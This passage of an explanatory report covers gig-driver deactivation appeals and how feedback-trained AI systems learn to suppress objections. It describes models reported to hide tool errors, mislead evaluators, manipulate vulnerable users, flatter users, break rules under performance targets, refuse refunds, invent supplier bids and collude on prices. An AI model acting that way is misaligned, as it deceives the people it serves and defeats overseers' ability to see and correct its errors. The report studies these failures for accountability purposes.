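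Other surveys have similar limits. WageIndicator cites a 2023 survey of 900 current app-based drivers, 40 percent of whom said a platform had deactivated them in the previous year. That is more than the share of drivers in Texas who had ever been deactivated, which suggests that the results depend heavily on who is surveyed. Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* draws on a survey of 727 drivers whom platforms had deactivated in the past five years, and criticises the appeals process as broken. Because every respondent had been deactivated, the survey can show what happens after a deactivation but not how common deactivations are.

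### Seattle's case files

Seattle has better evidence because a resolution centre kept files on drivers' cases. In 2020 the city gave Uber and Lyft drivers the right to challenge deactivations, and that right took effect in July 2021. The Drivers Union ran the centre to represent them. *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a University of Washington report, analyses about 1,400 of the centre's cases up to January 2023, along with a survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16.

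About 80 percent of the drivers who received help from the union regained access. The median suspension for these drivers was 111 days. This suggests that many had a case the platform would accept, but needed representation and patience to win it.

The 80 percent figure is easy to misread. In *FareShare*, Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) first present it as the share of deactivations that platforms overturn on appeal, and take it as a sign that the decisions are largely arbitrary. They later specify that it covers drivers who qualified for representation. Lyft objected that the University of Washington study looked only at the centre's cases and ignored other ways to request a review. The centre's files would not include drivers who settled quickly with Lyft or who gave up.

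A reactivation also does not always mean that the platform made a mistake, since a driver who was rightly suspended for an expired licence gets the account back after renewing it. More than half of the cases involved what Lindsey Schwartz, one of the researchers, called minor issues, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy of a document instead of the original. About 44 percent concerned safety. If every paperwork case had ended in reactivation, the overall rate would have reached 80 percent with about 55 percent of the safety cases reactivated. Some paperwork cases, though, were not the driver's fault, because they arose from false findings in automated background checks.

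The files also showed that the platforms deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but drivers of colour regained access more often. The researchers infer that platforms more often deactivated drivers of colour for problems that could be resolved. Lyft disputes the study's method. Without a working appeals process, the similar deactivation rates would have looked like evidence of equal treatment.

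The Stand, a union news site, reports that 80 percent of the surveyed drivers could reach a helpful representative at the union-run centre, but 23 percent of those strongly agreed that they could resolve unjust terminations with Uber and Lyft. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the second figure leaves out drivers who merely agreed, and because reaching a helpful person is easier than resolving a dispute.

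### Estimating lost wages

Washington State replaced the city's scheme for ride-hailing drivers with a statewide one in 2023. The union still represents drivers and can claim their lost earnings. Its lawyers add up what a driver earned in the 12 weeks before the deactivation, divide by 84 to get a daily average, and multiply by the number of days without access. For a driver who earned $8,400 in those weeks, or $100 a day, and lost access for 111 days, the claim would be $11,100 plus 12 percent interest. If the platform neither supplies earnings records nor accepts the driver's own, the claim uses a fixed $200 a day.

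The calculation is simple, but the evidence is hard to collect. Union staff photographed 12 weeks of earnings statements on drivers' phones and typed the figures into a spreadsheet. If the staff missed a week, the driver had to come in again. Some drivers could not open the app because the deactivation they were contesting had locked them out.

Rao and colleagues built a tool, FareShare, that fetches the trip records through a data company and produces the report. They estimate that it cuts the time needed to gather a driver's earnings data from 25 minutes to two and a half, and to write the report from two or three hours to two minutes. During a three-month trial that began in December 2024, 178 accounts were registered. The union's lawyers also used the data to check information the platforms had supplied.

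The tool's data sometimes failed to sync, and linking an account triggered security warnings from the platforms that frightened drivers. These warnings can be sensible protection against theft, but they can discourage drivers from gathering evidence. Fear of retaliation also made drivers wary of connecting their accounts to outside software. The tool estimates what a deactivation cost but doesn't assess whether it was justified. The figure of 178 counts sign-ups rather than successful claims.

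By the time of the paper, the union had helped to reactivate more than 1,400 drivers and recovered about $3.5 million, or about $2,500 per reactivated driver. That average equals 12 to 13 days at the fixed rate, but the amounts varied widely, and some drivers were reactivated without any payment. The payments do little to protect drivers who never make a claim, just as penalties for insurers that lose appeals do little for people who never appeal.

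The state appeals process also excludes many serious accusations. Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* lists discrimination, harassment, assault and deliberate fraud among them. According to GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state*, Uber's agreement under the law covers about 35,000 drivers and contains similar exclusions. There are good reasons to treat an assault allegation differently from an expired licence, but the exclusions also shut out drivers whom a platform falsely accuses of fraud, who have an especially strong reason to appeal.

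### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, four drivers from Britain and Portugal challenged Uber's decision to deactivate them for fraud. The other two, one against each company, concerned access to data. WageIndicator notes that the drivers in the Ola case asked about the company's "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and about how it allocated journeys.

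The fraud case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. Uber replied that its employees had reviewed the software's findings. If a court accepts such a review as genuine, Article 22 does not apply, because the decision was not solely automated. Drivers could therefore lose a legal right to contest a decision even when the reviewing employee approves whatever the software proposes.

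The appeal court rejected Uber's argument, which the lower court had accepted, and found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister on the drivers' side. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, notes that the drivers had no personal contact with Uber about the accusation. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had also told them its decision was final. A reviewer who never asks the driver for an explanation can check whether the software followed its rules, but may not discover that a closed road caused an odd route.

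The court treated several other decisions as automated, including assigning rides, setting prices and rating drivers. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* explains that drivers are therefore entitled to information about the logic of these decisions, and to meaningful human review if they object. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information that drivers need to understand a decision.

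The drivers won their case but did not get a prompt explanation. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The rulings concern how the companies made their decisions and what they must disclose, so they do not show how often the fraud flags were wrong.

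### The platforms' account and the question of motive

Platforms argue they have to act quickly to protect customers and other drivers. If a passenger reports an assault, leaving the driver on the road during a long investigation could be dangerous. Uber says humans control its "rigorous evaluation process" and that safety regulations force it to restrict drivers whose documents have problems. Lyft says unnecessary deactivations hurt its business and that it aims to deactivate drivers only to keep its community safe. Amazon told Human Rights Watch that automated technology does not terminate Flex drivers and that "there is always a human involved".

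Some secrecy also has a purpose. A company that explains exactly which pattern of trips triggered a fraud flag may help fraudsters avoid detection, and a detailed complaint may identify the passenger who made it. But these reasons do not justify withholding everything, because a platform could usually give the date and type of accusation without revealing how its software works.

Human involvement alone is a weak assurance, since Cigna's doctors also signed every PxDx denial. *Fired by Bot at Amazon*, a 2021 Bloomberg investigation, describes Flex drivers who believed software had fired them unfairly and who struggled to get a proper response to their appeals. Amazon dismissed their complaints as anecdotal. Bloomberg interviewed only a small group of drivers, so its reporting cannot show how often such mistakes occur.

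Former Amazon managers told Bloomberg that the company had expected mistakes but considered it cheaper to trust the algorithms than to pay people to investigate, as long as it could easily replace the drivers. That would explain why the appeals process was weak even if no one at Amazon cared about the appeal rate.

There is good evidence that missing reasons, locked accounts and slow replies obstruct workers' objections. The evidence that platforms designed these obstacles to improve a process metric is much weaker. None of the surveys or court rulings above identifies a manager with a target for fewer appeals. Saving on support staff or being too cautious about fraud would produce many of the same obstacles. An internal memo linking bonuses to appeal numbers, or a change to the appeal form shortly before a reporting deadline, would be stronger evidence.

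### New duties for platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses several of these steps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, and the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can discuss the decision with a contact person and request a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation.

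The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee automated systems the training and authority to override the systems' decisions, and to protect these overseers from dismissal for doing so. This goes further than requiring a human to sign off on decisions, though a regulator would still have to check how often overseers actually override the software. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

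Seattle passed a separate law for other app-based workers, such as food couriers, which took effect in January 2025. It covers companies with at least 250 app-based workers worldwide, according to Mondaq's *Additional Protections for Seattle App-Based Workers Take Effect on January 1, 2025*. Companies must normally give 14 days' notice before deactivating a worker and provide the records behind the decision. The worker then has 90 days to challenge it, and the company has 14 days to reply unless there are extraordinary circumstances. The company can deactivate a worker immediately for egregious misconduct, such as assault or fraud.

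The law also addresses workers' fear of retaliation. Companies may not deactivate them for contacting the company or asserting their legal rights, according to a fact sheet from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2025). A significant cut in the offers a worker receives can also count as deactivation, so a platform cannot avoid the rules simply by sending someone less work.

Uber and Instacart sued to block Seattle's law on deactivating app-based workers, arguing that it was too vague and violated their freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to suspend it. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards reported in its statement on the ruling, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026), that 249 workers had sought information about the law since January 2025. City staff had helped more than 30 workers regain access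 and made companies repeat the deactivation process in more than 20 cases. These figures do not give an appeal rate, because they cover contacts with the city rather than challenges to the companies, and the statement does not include the number of deactivations.

Companies must report both numbers to the city every quarter. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* (2025) also asks for the length of deactivations, with percentiles as well as averages. Unlike the Phoenix waiting times, these figures include people who are still waiting, because an unresolved deactivation is counted up to the last day of the quarter. But a permanent deactivation five days before the end of the quarter counts as five days, so a company could report a short median even if few of its workers ever return. The city can request more detailed records to check the totals.

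Until 1 June 2027, Seattle can check only whether a company followed the procedure for deactivating a worker, not whether its reason was permissible, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* page. A company that sends a timely notice, provides its records and rejects the worker's challenge within 14 days can satisfy the city even if its reason is bad, though the worker can still sue.

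## Why a system trained on feedback learns to avoid objections

In the cases so far, people set up the obstacles to objecting, though often for other reasons. Software that learns from feedback can create similar obstacles without anyone planning them, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If the score drops when people object, the software may learn to make better decisions, but it may also learn to keep people from objecting.

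### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and a reward function gives each result a numerical score. Training adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The resulting rule for how to act in any situation is called a policy.

Writing a reward function is easy for a game with points but hard for a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. Developers therefore often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

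Suppose an insurer uses reinforcement learning to train software that decides claims and writes the letters. To limit its spending, the insurer awards the software one point per refusal, and it deducts five points per appeal. Without the reward for refusals, the best policy would be to approve everything. With it, a refusal is worth 1 − 5p points on average, where p is the chance of an appeal. Refusing someone with a 10 percent chance of appealing gains half a point, and refusing someone with a 30 percent chance loses half a point. Training would push the software to refuse the first person and pay the second, even if the first had the better claim. It would also favour any wording that lowers p from 30 to 10 percent, because that turns a loss into a gain.

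The software can learn to avoid appeals without any concept of what an appeal is. Training varies its letters slightly, and the versions that few people contest become more common. Researchers call this kind of gaming reward hacking. The reward still encourages accuracy to some extent, because people are probably more likely to appeal against wrong refusals, but this effect can be too weak to matter.

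### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they disagree about at least one pair of policies. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under the two functions. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

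One example is a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Its owner can safely reward it for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom. But if the owner rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have those two clean. Roughly, an owner can safely leave tasks out of the reward if their combined value is no greater than the value of each task that stays in.

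The number of appeals easily fails this test. In the earlier example, halving an insurer's 100 errors left 10 appeals and 40 uncorrected errors. If the insurer instead made all 100 errors but wrote letters so confusing that only one error in 20 led to an appeal, there would be 5 appeals and 95 uncorrected errors. The confusing letters produce half as many appeals but leave more than twice as many errors uncorrected.

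Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if it never scores one policy above another that is better by the true reward. They prove that almost no proxy qualifies if the system can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random. The only exceptions are proxies that score every policy the same, which are useless, and proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

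The proof is simplest for a system that can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies throughout. If two reward functions never disagree, they share a best policy and a worst policy, and tossing a weighted coin between these two can produce any average score in between. Suppose a third policy gets 60 percent of the way from worst to best on decision quality and 80 percent of the way on the appeal rate. Choosing the best policy 70 percent of the time and the worst policy otherwise gets 70 percent of the way on both measures. This is better than the third policy on quality but worse on the appeal rate, so the two measures disagree. They can agree on every comparison only if each policy gets equally far on both scales. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to systems that choose their actions afresh in each situation, and show that it holds even among only policies that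 are close to the best or nearly free of randomness.

The result changes if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies. There is then always some proxy that never reverses the true ranking and is neither useless nor identical to it, though an insurer may not be able to measure it. An insurer could try to make appeals work as a proxy by letting training choose among only three decision rules, all with the same letters and appeal form. If the rules make 100, 70 and 50 errors and one in five errors leads to an appeal, they produce 20, 14 and 10 appeals, which is the right order. But this requires wrongly refused people to be equally likely to appeal under every rule. A rule that shifts its errors towards people who rarely appeal would break the ranking again, even if the letters stayed the same.

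Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. One misranked pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if it would never come up in training, so the theorem does not predict how often gaming happens. It also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) gives a less strict definition that is more useful to someone buying a system. It starts from a reference policy, such as what the insurer's staff do now, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. A buyer would therefore ask whether the trained system decides worse than the staff it replaces. To answer that, the buyer needs an error rate for both,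 which cannot be worked out from appeal rates.

### What happens to the qualities nobody measures

An organisation can know that a proxy can mislead without knowing how much it could lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a person who cares about several qualities of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. All the qualities draw on the same limited resource, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

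Their example is a website that recommends content and has four goals, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of its community. The same arithmetic works for a benefits agency that wants speed, few appeals, careful reading and clear reasons. Each quality gets a score, the true value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Because the scores are squared, each further point in a quality uses up more of that limit than the last. The agency rewards its system only for speed and few appeals.

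| | Speed | Few appeals | Careful reading | Clear reasons | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early in training | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the reward and the true value rise together, because the agency had been slow and taking slightly less care made it much faster. After that the reward keeps rising while the true value falls, until the agency is worse off than at the start. An evaluator early in training would correctly conclude that the system was an improvement, but the rewarded total would not show when this stopped being true.

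Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every unrewarded quality ends at its lowest possible level. As long as some careful reading is left, the system can trade a bit of it for more speed and raise its reward, so the process has not settled. They also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. An ignored quality must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world far in any direction must end in something either impossible or bad. In the table, the damage stops at 14.1 only because careful reading cannot fall below zero.

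These results depend on the qualities competing with each other. Careful reading and speed compete for a reviewer's time, but an agency with badly organised files could improve both for a while. The model also assumes that the robot pursues the same reward forever and optimises it completely, whereas real agencies change their targets and stop training when they run out of money or patience.

Two remedies work in the model. The first is to stop the robot from changing anything that its reward leaves out. An agency could do part of this by freezing its letters, forms and deadlines while it trains the decision software. The second is to revise the reward often, each time including the qualities that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise its reward. People must also see the state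 of every quality at each revision, and an agency that could see its uncorrected errors that clearly would have little need for an appeal rate.

A reward can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give a lot of credit for reaching the real goal and a little for a step towards it. In its main example, a system that reaches the goal must then wait a very long time before it can try again, so it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate step forever. A complaints chatbot could fail in this way if it earned a small reward for every polite exchange and a large one for settling the complaint. If settling took long enough, the chatbot would earn more by continuing to chat. The example requires a long wait and a step that the system can repeat, both of which are common in complaints departments.

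### An evaluator who sees only the file

People who rate a system's work often see a log or a case file, not what happened to the person concerned. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF does when evaluators have such a partial view. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software on someone's computer and the evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log contains no message about one of the programs, the assistant may not have tried to install it, or it may have failed and hidden the error. When the evaluator usually assumes that the assistant didn't try, training rewards it for hiding errors.

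A claims chatbot offers the same opportunity. Let a case with a satisfied customer be worth 2 points, one with a recorded objection −5, and one in which the chatbot put the customer off objecting −8. The evaluator cannot distinguish the first from the last, because both files are quiet. If the evaluator thinks that a share p of quiet files conceal an objection, a quiet file gets an average score of

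2 × (1 − p) − 8 × p = 2 − 10p.

An evaluator who suspects that one quiet file in ten hides an objection would give each quiet file 1 point. That is six points more than the −5 for an honest file with an objection, although a file with a hidden objection should get −8. Discouraging customers from objecting therefore raises the system's score unless the evaluator suspects at least 70 percent of quiet files (p ≥ 0.7).

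Too much suspicion causes a different problem. A chatbot that loses points for quiet files could make every satisfied customer state in writing that they have no complaint. The evaluator would then have an accurate picture, but the statements would waste everyone's time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They use "deceptive inflation" for a system that looks better by making the evaluator overestimate it more. They prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that looks best to the evaluator but is not truly the best, the policy must show at least one of these two faults compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

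The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that evaluators compare an unlimited number of cases, and that they mostly prefer what they believe to be better. Real evaluators are less consistent, but Lang and colleagues don't expect that to improve the outcome. More importantly, the evaluator does not know the system's policy. An evaluator who knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly would give a lower rating to a chatbot that discourages customers, even without opening a file, but Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

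The researchers also tried telling the training algorithm what the evaluator could and could not see. In four small simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the adjusted version found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those to luck. Even with this adjustment, if two outcomes always produce the same log, no number of ratings of logs can reveal how the evaluator would value each outcome. So an insurer whose files omit informal complaints would not solve the problem by hiring more people to rate the files.

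### Wrong answers that people accept

The theory does not establish whether ordinary training, with real people and realistic rewards, leads systems to learn such tricks. Two experiments from 2024 tested this on small language models.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether training made a model more often right or only more convincing. In the first task, the model read a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote short programs. The researchers knew the correct answers and had thorough tests for the programs.

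The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from a reward model trained on public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot had shown that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests.

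Then 35 people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct judgements. The wrong outputs in the table are for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Incorrect judgements overall, before → after | Rise in approval |
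|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgements | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved, so most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. After training, the question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and produced more believable false evidence. The programming model produced more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading it, and its faulty programs often passed all the evaluators' tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so they were not putting in less effort.

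A refusal letter resembles these arguments. If 100 people were wrongly refused and appealed whenever they recognised the mistake, the rates in the first row would cut appeals from 59 to 35, even though all 100 decisions would still be wrong. In practice, a refused patient has more than three minutes and more at stake than a small bonus, but often knows less about the subject than a paid evaluator who has the passage at hand.

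As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The study covers only two tasks, though, and the time limits probably made the evaluators easier to fool. The researchers also built the programming reward to imitate hasty evaluators, so that part of the experiment is less natural than the rest.

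### Targeting the users who can be swayed

In the second experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the users it talked to. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, training made the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. The next round began with the updated model.

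One of the four settings closely matches the problem of hidden objections. A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. Over several rounds, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to act as if it had not tried yet. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, so they had nothing to complain about. For instance, it questioned whether they wanted to go to New York in that weather.

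In the other settings, users talked about their problems as if to a therapist, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political topics. In the therapy setting, some simulated users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged violence, theft or drug abuse. The model had been through safety training and almost never gave such replies at first, but it learned to give them.

Most real users would react differently, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with only 2 percent of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Most users rated sound advice highly and a few rated harmful encouragement highly, so treating the two groups differently earned more reward than treating everyone the same way. For the same reason, an insurer's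 software could learn to treat people differently depending on how likely they are to appeal.

A small target group also makes the behaviour harder to discover. If the model harmed everyone in the 2 percent and nobody else, a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no harm. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not flag the model either. This is one reason anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour, has to cover the kinds of cases that appeared in training.

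Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. Adding examples from safety training improved the model's results in safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75 percent of the data. They also used a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model mainly switched methods. The filter caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, so the model learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. Similarly, a company that bans one way of suppressing complaints may find its software using another that is harder to ban.

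The experiment's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers decided how users would react, and they describe the set-up in one setting as unrealistic. The descriptions of vulnerable users also said that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though a further test without this hint gave similar results. The experiment shows what training does when some users reward bad behaviour, but it doesn't measure how many such users there are.

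The largest model in either experiment was Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and current systems are far more capable. Williams and colleagues expected better training methods to make manipulation more effective. Later evidence comes from larger systems, including one that hundreds of millions of people were using.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

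*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an OpenAI update led to sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

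Most of the checks before the launch looked good. The model did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions for areas such as math, coding and general chat. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and no test required for a launch measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the users' reactions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

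The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users reward agreeable replies, a model that has learned to give them will do well in both training and the test. An insurer would repeat this mistake if it trained a system to attract few appeals and then took a low appeal rate as proof that the system worked.

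The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The flaw was easy for users to notice. A wrong refusal would probably take longer to discover, because each person sees only their own letter and may believe it.

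This episode involved real users, unlike the 2024 experiments with simulated ratings, but it is weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The company promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

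### Agents with performance targets

A model can also game a target that appears only in its instructions. Companies can set targets for AI agents, much as they would for staff. These agents are language models that carry out long tasks on their own, for instance by sending emails and placing orders.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 leading models on scenarios with performance targets. Each scenario had one version that instructed the model to achieve a particular result and another that only put it under pressure from a performance indicator, so that any decision to break an ethical, legal or safety rule was the model's own. The rate of violations ranged from 0.0 to 62.8 percent across the models, and most models broke rules in at least 25 percent of cases. Some models later judged their own actions to be unethical,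 so a lack of ethical knowledge does not explain the violations.

The designers wrote the scenarios to tempt the agents, so these rates do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. The differences between models are more informative. If one model resists the pressure every time and another gives in most of the time, the target alone does not determine the result, and a buyer can learn something by testing several models. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) gives agents tasks with explicit limits, such as a budget or a banned tool, and varies the pressure to break those limits. In a control case with little pressure, the agent recognised that it could not reach the goal within the rules and refused.

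In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business for a year and tries to make as much money as possible. Customers sometimes complain and ask for refunds, but the agent's target doesn't count their complaints. Claude World, an unofficial website about Anthropic's AI models, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies in its end-of-year review. According to the model, not paying refunds for alleged quality problems had saved hundreds of dollars.

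Later models varied:

- Claude Opus 4.8 showed no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that the company could find, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, but earned much less than earlier models.
- Claude Fable 5 went back to deceptive negotiation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how it invented a cheaper rival offer to put pressure on a supplier. In the company's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.
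- Claude Opus 5 ended with a record average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which relies on a report by TechCrunch, writes that it ignored complaints that should have led to refunds and made up bids from suppliers.

Opus 4.8's honesty may not fully explain its lower profits. Andon Labs also found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and often left its machine mostly empty, which would have cost it money however it treated its customers. Opus 5's results also depended on its rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) explains that it competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and the three could email each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices.

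Of the behaviors in these tests, ignoring refund requests comes closest to suppression. The evidence is weak. It comes from press reports and one model's summary of its own year, and some of the customers may have had no good reason to complain. The motive also differs, because an agent that keeps refund money is pursuing profit, as Cigna was with PxDx, and doesn't need to make its complaint figures look good.

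### From ratings to appeals

None of these experiments trained a system on appeals or complaints, so applying their results to appeal rates requires some inference. How well the results apply depends first on what the system controls. Software that only approves or refuses claims cannot write a misleading letter, so it can reduce appeals only by deciding better, refusing less or refusing people who are less likely to object. A chatbot that also explains the refusal and answers questions about it can do everything the models in the 2024 experiments did, including giving convincing but false reasons and talking people out of their plans.

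Appeals also arrive more slowly than ratings. A user can give a thumbs-down within seconds, but an appeal may come weeks after the decision, and its result months later. At an appeal rate of 2 percent, 1,000 refusals produce only 20 appeals. The delay and the small number of appeals would make gaming slower to learn, especially for a small agency's system. A large insurer's system would have far more appeals to learn from, so people would have less protection against it. The delay would slow legitimate learning from mistakes just as much.

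The most worrying difference is in how the systems handle people who don't respond. A system that learns from ratings can ignore conversations that nobody rated. For one that learns from appeals, the obvious choice is to count a refusal without an appeal as a success. Training would then reward the system for refusing people who gave up, misunderstood the letter or never received it. The insurer could avoid this by leaving uncontested refusals out of the training data, but the system would then learn only from people who appeal, whose cases may differ from the rest.

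A direct experiment would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could create simulated claims with known correct answers, train two copies of a model to decide them and write the decision letters, and require both to refuse the same number of claims. They would reward one copy for accuracy and the other for few appeals. They could then count how many of each copy's wrong refusals went uncorrected. The result would depend heavily on how they made simulated claimants respond to a bad letter. Data from real claimants, such as the share who abandon an appeal form or fail to spot a mistake in a letter, would make the result more convincing.

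## Signs of gaming in reported figures

Outsiders can rarely experiment on an organisation's software or read its internal memos, but they can often get its figures. Gaming may leave traces in those figures, such as cases bunched just inside a target.

### Bunching at eight minutes

From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some services managed only 40 percent in 1999–2000. The government then made the target a key part of the star ratings it published for each service, and by the end of 2002–03 even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent.

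The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspection body, found evidence in the recorded times that a third of the services had "corrected" them. A graph of response times should slope down fairly steadily after its peak, with some random bumps. Some of these services instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff recorded responses of eight to nine minutes as under eight.

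To measure a spike, an analyst has to estimate what the graph would look like without the target. Suppose a service has the following records.

| Response time | Recorded calls | Smooth curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 minutes | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| 5–6 minutes | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 6–7 minutes | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 7–8 minutes | 140 | 100 | +40 |
| 8–9 minutes | 50 | 90 | −40 |
| 9–10 minutes | 80 | 80 | 0 |
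| 10–11 minutes | 70 | 70 | 0 |

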